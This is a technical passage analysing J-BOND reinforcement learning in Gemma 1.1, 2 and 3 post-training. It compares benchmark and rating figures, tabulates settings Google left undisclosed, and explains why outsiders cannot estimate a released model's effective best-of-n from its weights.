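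In conversations based on 500 scenarios, human raters gave Gemma 1.1 7B an average satisfaction score of 3.32 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 2B scored 3.64 with less than a third of the parameters of the older 7B model. The Gemma 2 models also had new pretraining, in which the 2B and 9B versions learned from a larger teacher model, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the reinforcement-learning step helped.

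*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning phase "based on improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP. The report names BOND, the general approach, but not J-BOND, and its account of post-training doesn't explain the improvements. It is therefore unclear from the report whether Gemma 3 kept the best-of-2 target, the EMA anchor or the two-valued reward.

J-BOND may have changed in an important way for Gemma 3, because the rewards included feedback from running code and checks of mathematical answers against known solutions, as well as WARM's averaged reward models, trained on human feedback. Pass-or-fail checks produce many ties, which weaken both best-of-2 selection and J-BOND's crude reward. An improved version would have to handle these ties, perhaps by adding the different rewards together. But heavy optimisation is less risky with these checks than with a learned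 reward model, because padding an answer can't turn a wrong number into a right one.

| Released models | Description of the algorithm | Source of the link to J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B | "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" | Named in the July 2024 BOND paper |
| RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, CodeGemma 1.1 | J-BOND, according to the BOND paper | Named in the July 2024 BOND paper |
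| Gemma 2 | "a similar RLHF algorithm as Gemma 1.1" | Inferred through Gemma 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 | "improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP | BOND named, J-BOND not |

Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 2 27B. Its preliminary rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers, was 1338, compared with 1220. On the Elo scale, that gap corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The team credits much of the progress to its new post-training recipe, which combined BOND with distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, new data and new rewards. The ablations in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* concentrate on architecture and vision, so BOND's contribution remains unmeasured. The report dates from March 2025 and does not cover how Google DeepMind trains newer models.

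### What is missing for the released models

The next table compares the published settings of the Gemma 7B experiment with the information about released models in the BOND paper and the post-training sections of the three Gemma reports.

| Quantity | Gemma 7B experiment | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor rate η | 0.02 | Undisclosed |
| Extra penalty γ | 0 in the anchor ablation, not stated for the REINFORCE comparison | Undisclosed |
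| Number of steps | Only in plots | Undisclosed |
| Final KL | Only in plots | Undisclosed |
| Reward model | "Large", not identified | General type only, and relative size for Gemma 2 |
| Stopping rule | None stated, best of several checkpoints for the benchmarks | Undisclosed |

Without these figures, nobody outside Google can calculate the effective n of a released model. The number of steps would be of little use without η and γ. In the ideal model of the moving anchor, 500 steps give an effective n of about 145 with either η = 0.01 and γ = 0 or η = 0.05 and γ = 2, but about 5 × 10²⁰ with η = 0.1 and γ = 0. Sessa and colleagues tried all three settings on Gemma 2B. A policy that lags behind its target would reach much smaller values, so an outsider would also need to know how closely the policy followed its target.

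Effective n is hard to measure from the released weights alone because both the win rate and the average log quantile require the original reward model and the reference policy. The published human win rates, such as Gemma 1.1 7B's 61.2%, can't replace these measures because people judged the responses and the opponent was a Mistral model.

Computing the KL requires only the reference policy, but for Gemma that is the model after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. *Gemma* describes the release of pretrained and fully fine-tuned checkpoints and mentions no release of the model in between. The pretrained model is a poor replacement because the KL would then include every change from supervised fine-tuning. For example, instruction-tuned Gemma models finish an answer with a special end-of-turn marker. If the pretrained model gave that marker a probability of one in 10,000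 where the tuned model gives it a probability near one, the marker alone would add 9.2 nats to the KL and multiply the estimated n by 10,000.

For Gemma 2, even complete training logs would not directly give the effective n of the released model, because its weights are an average of several models. If averaging weights acts as a geometric mixture, as in the earlier derivation for the anchor, an equal average of two policies with effective n of 100 and 1,000 has an effective n of 550. Real averages may differ, and a single n would not describe policies trained with different reward models. Releasing the supervised checkpoint would at least let outsiders measure the final model's KL from it and convert that to a rough upper limit on n for long answers.
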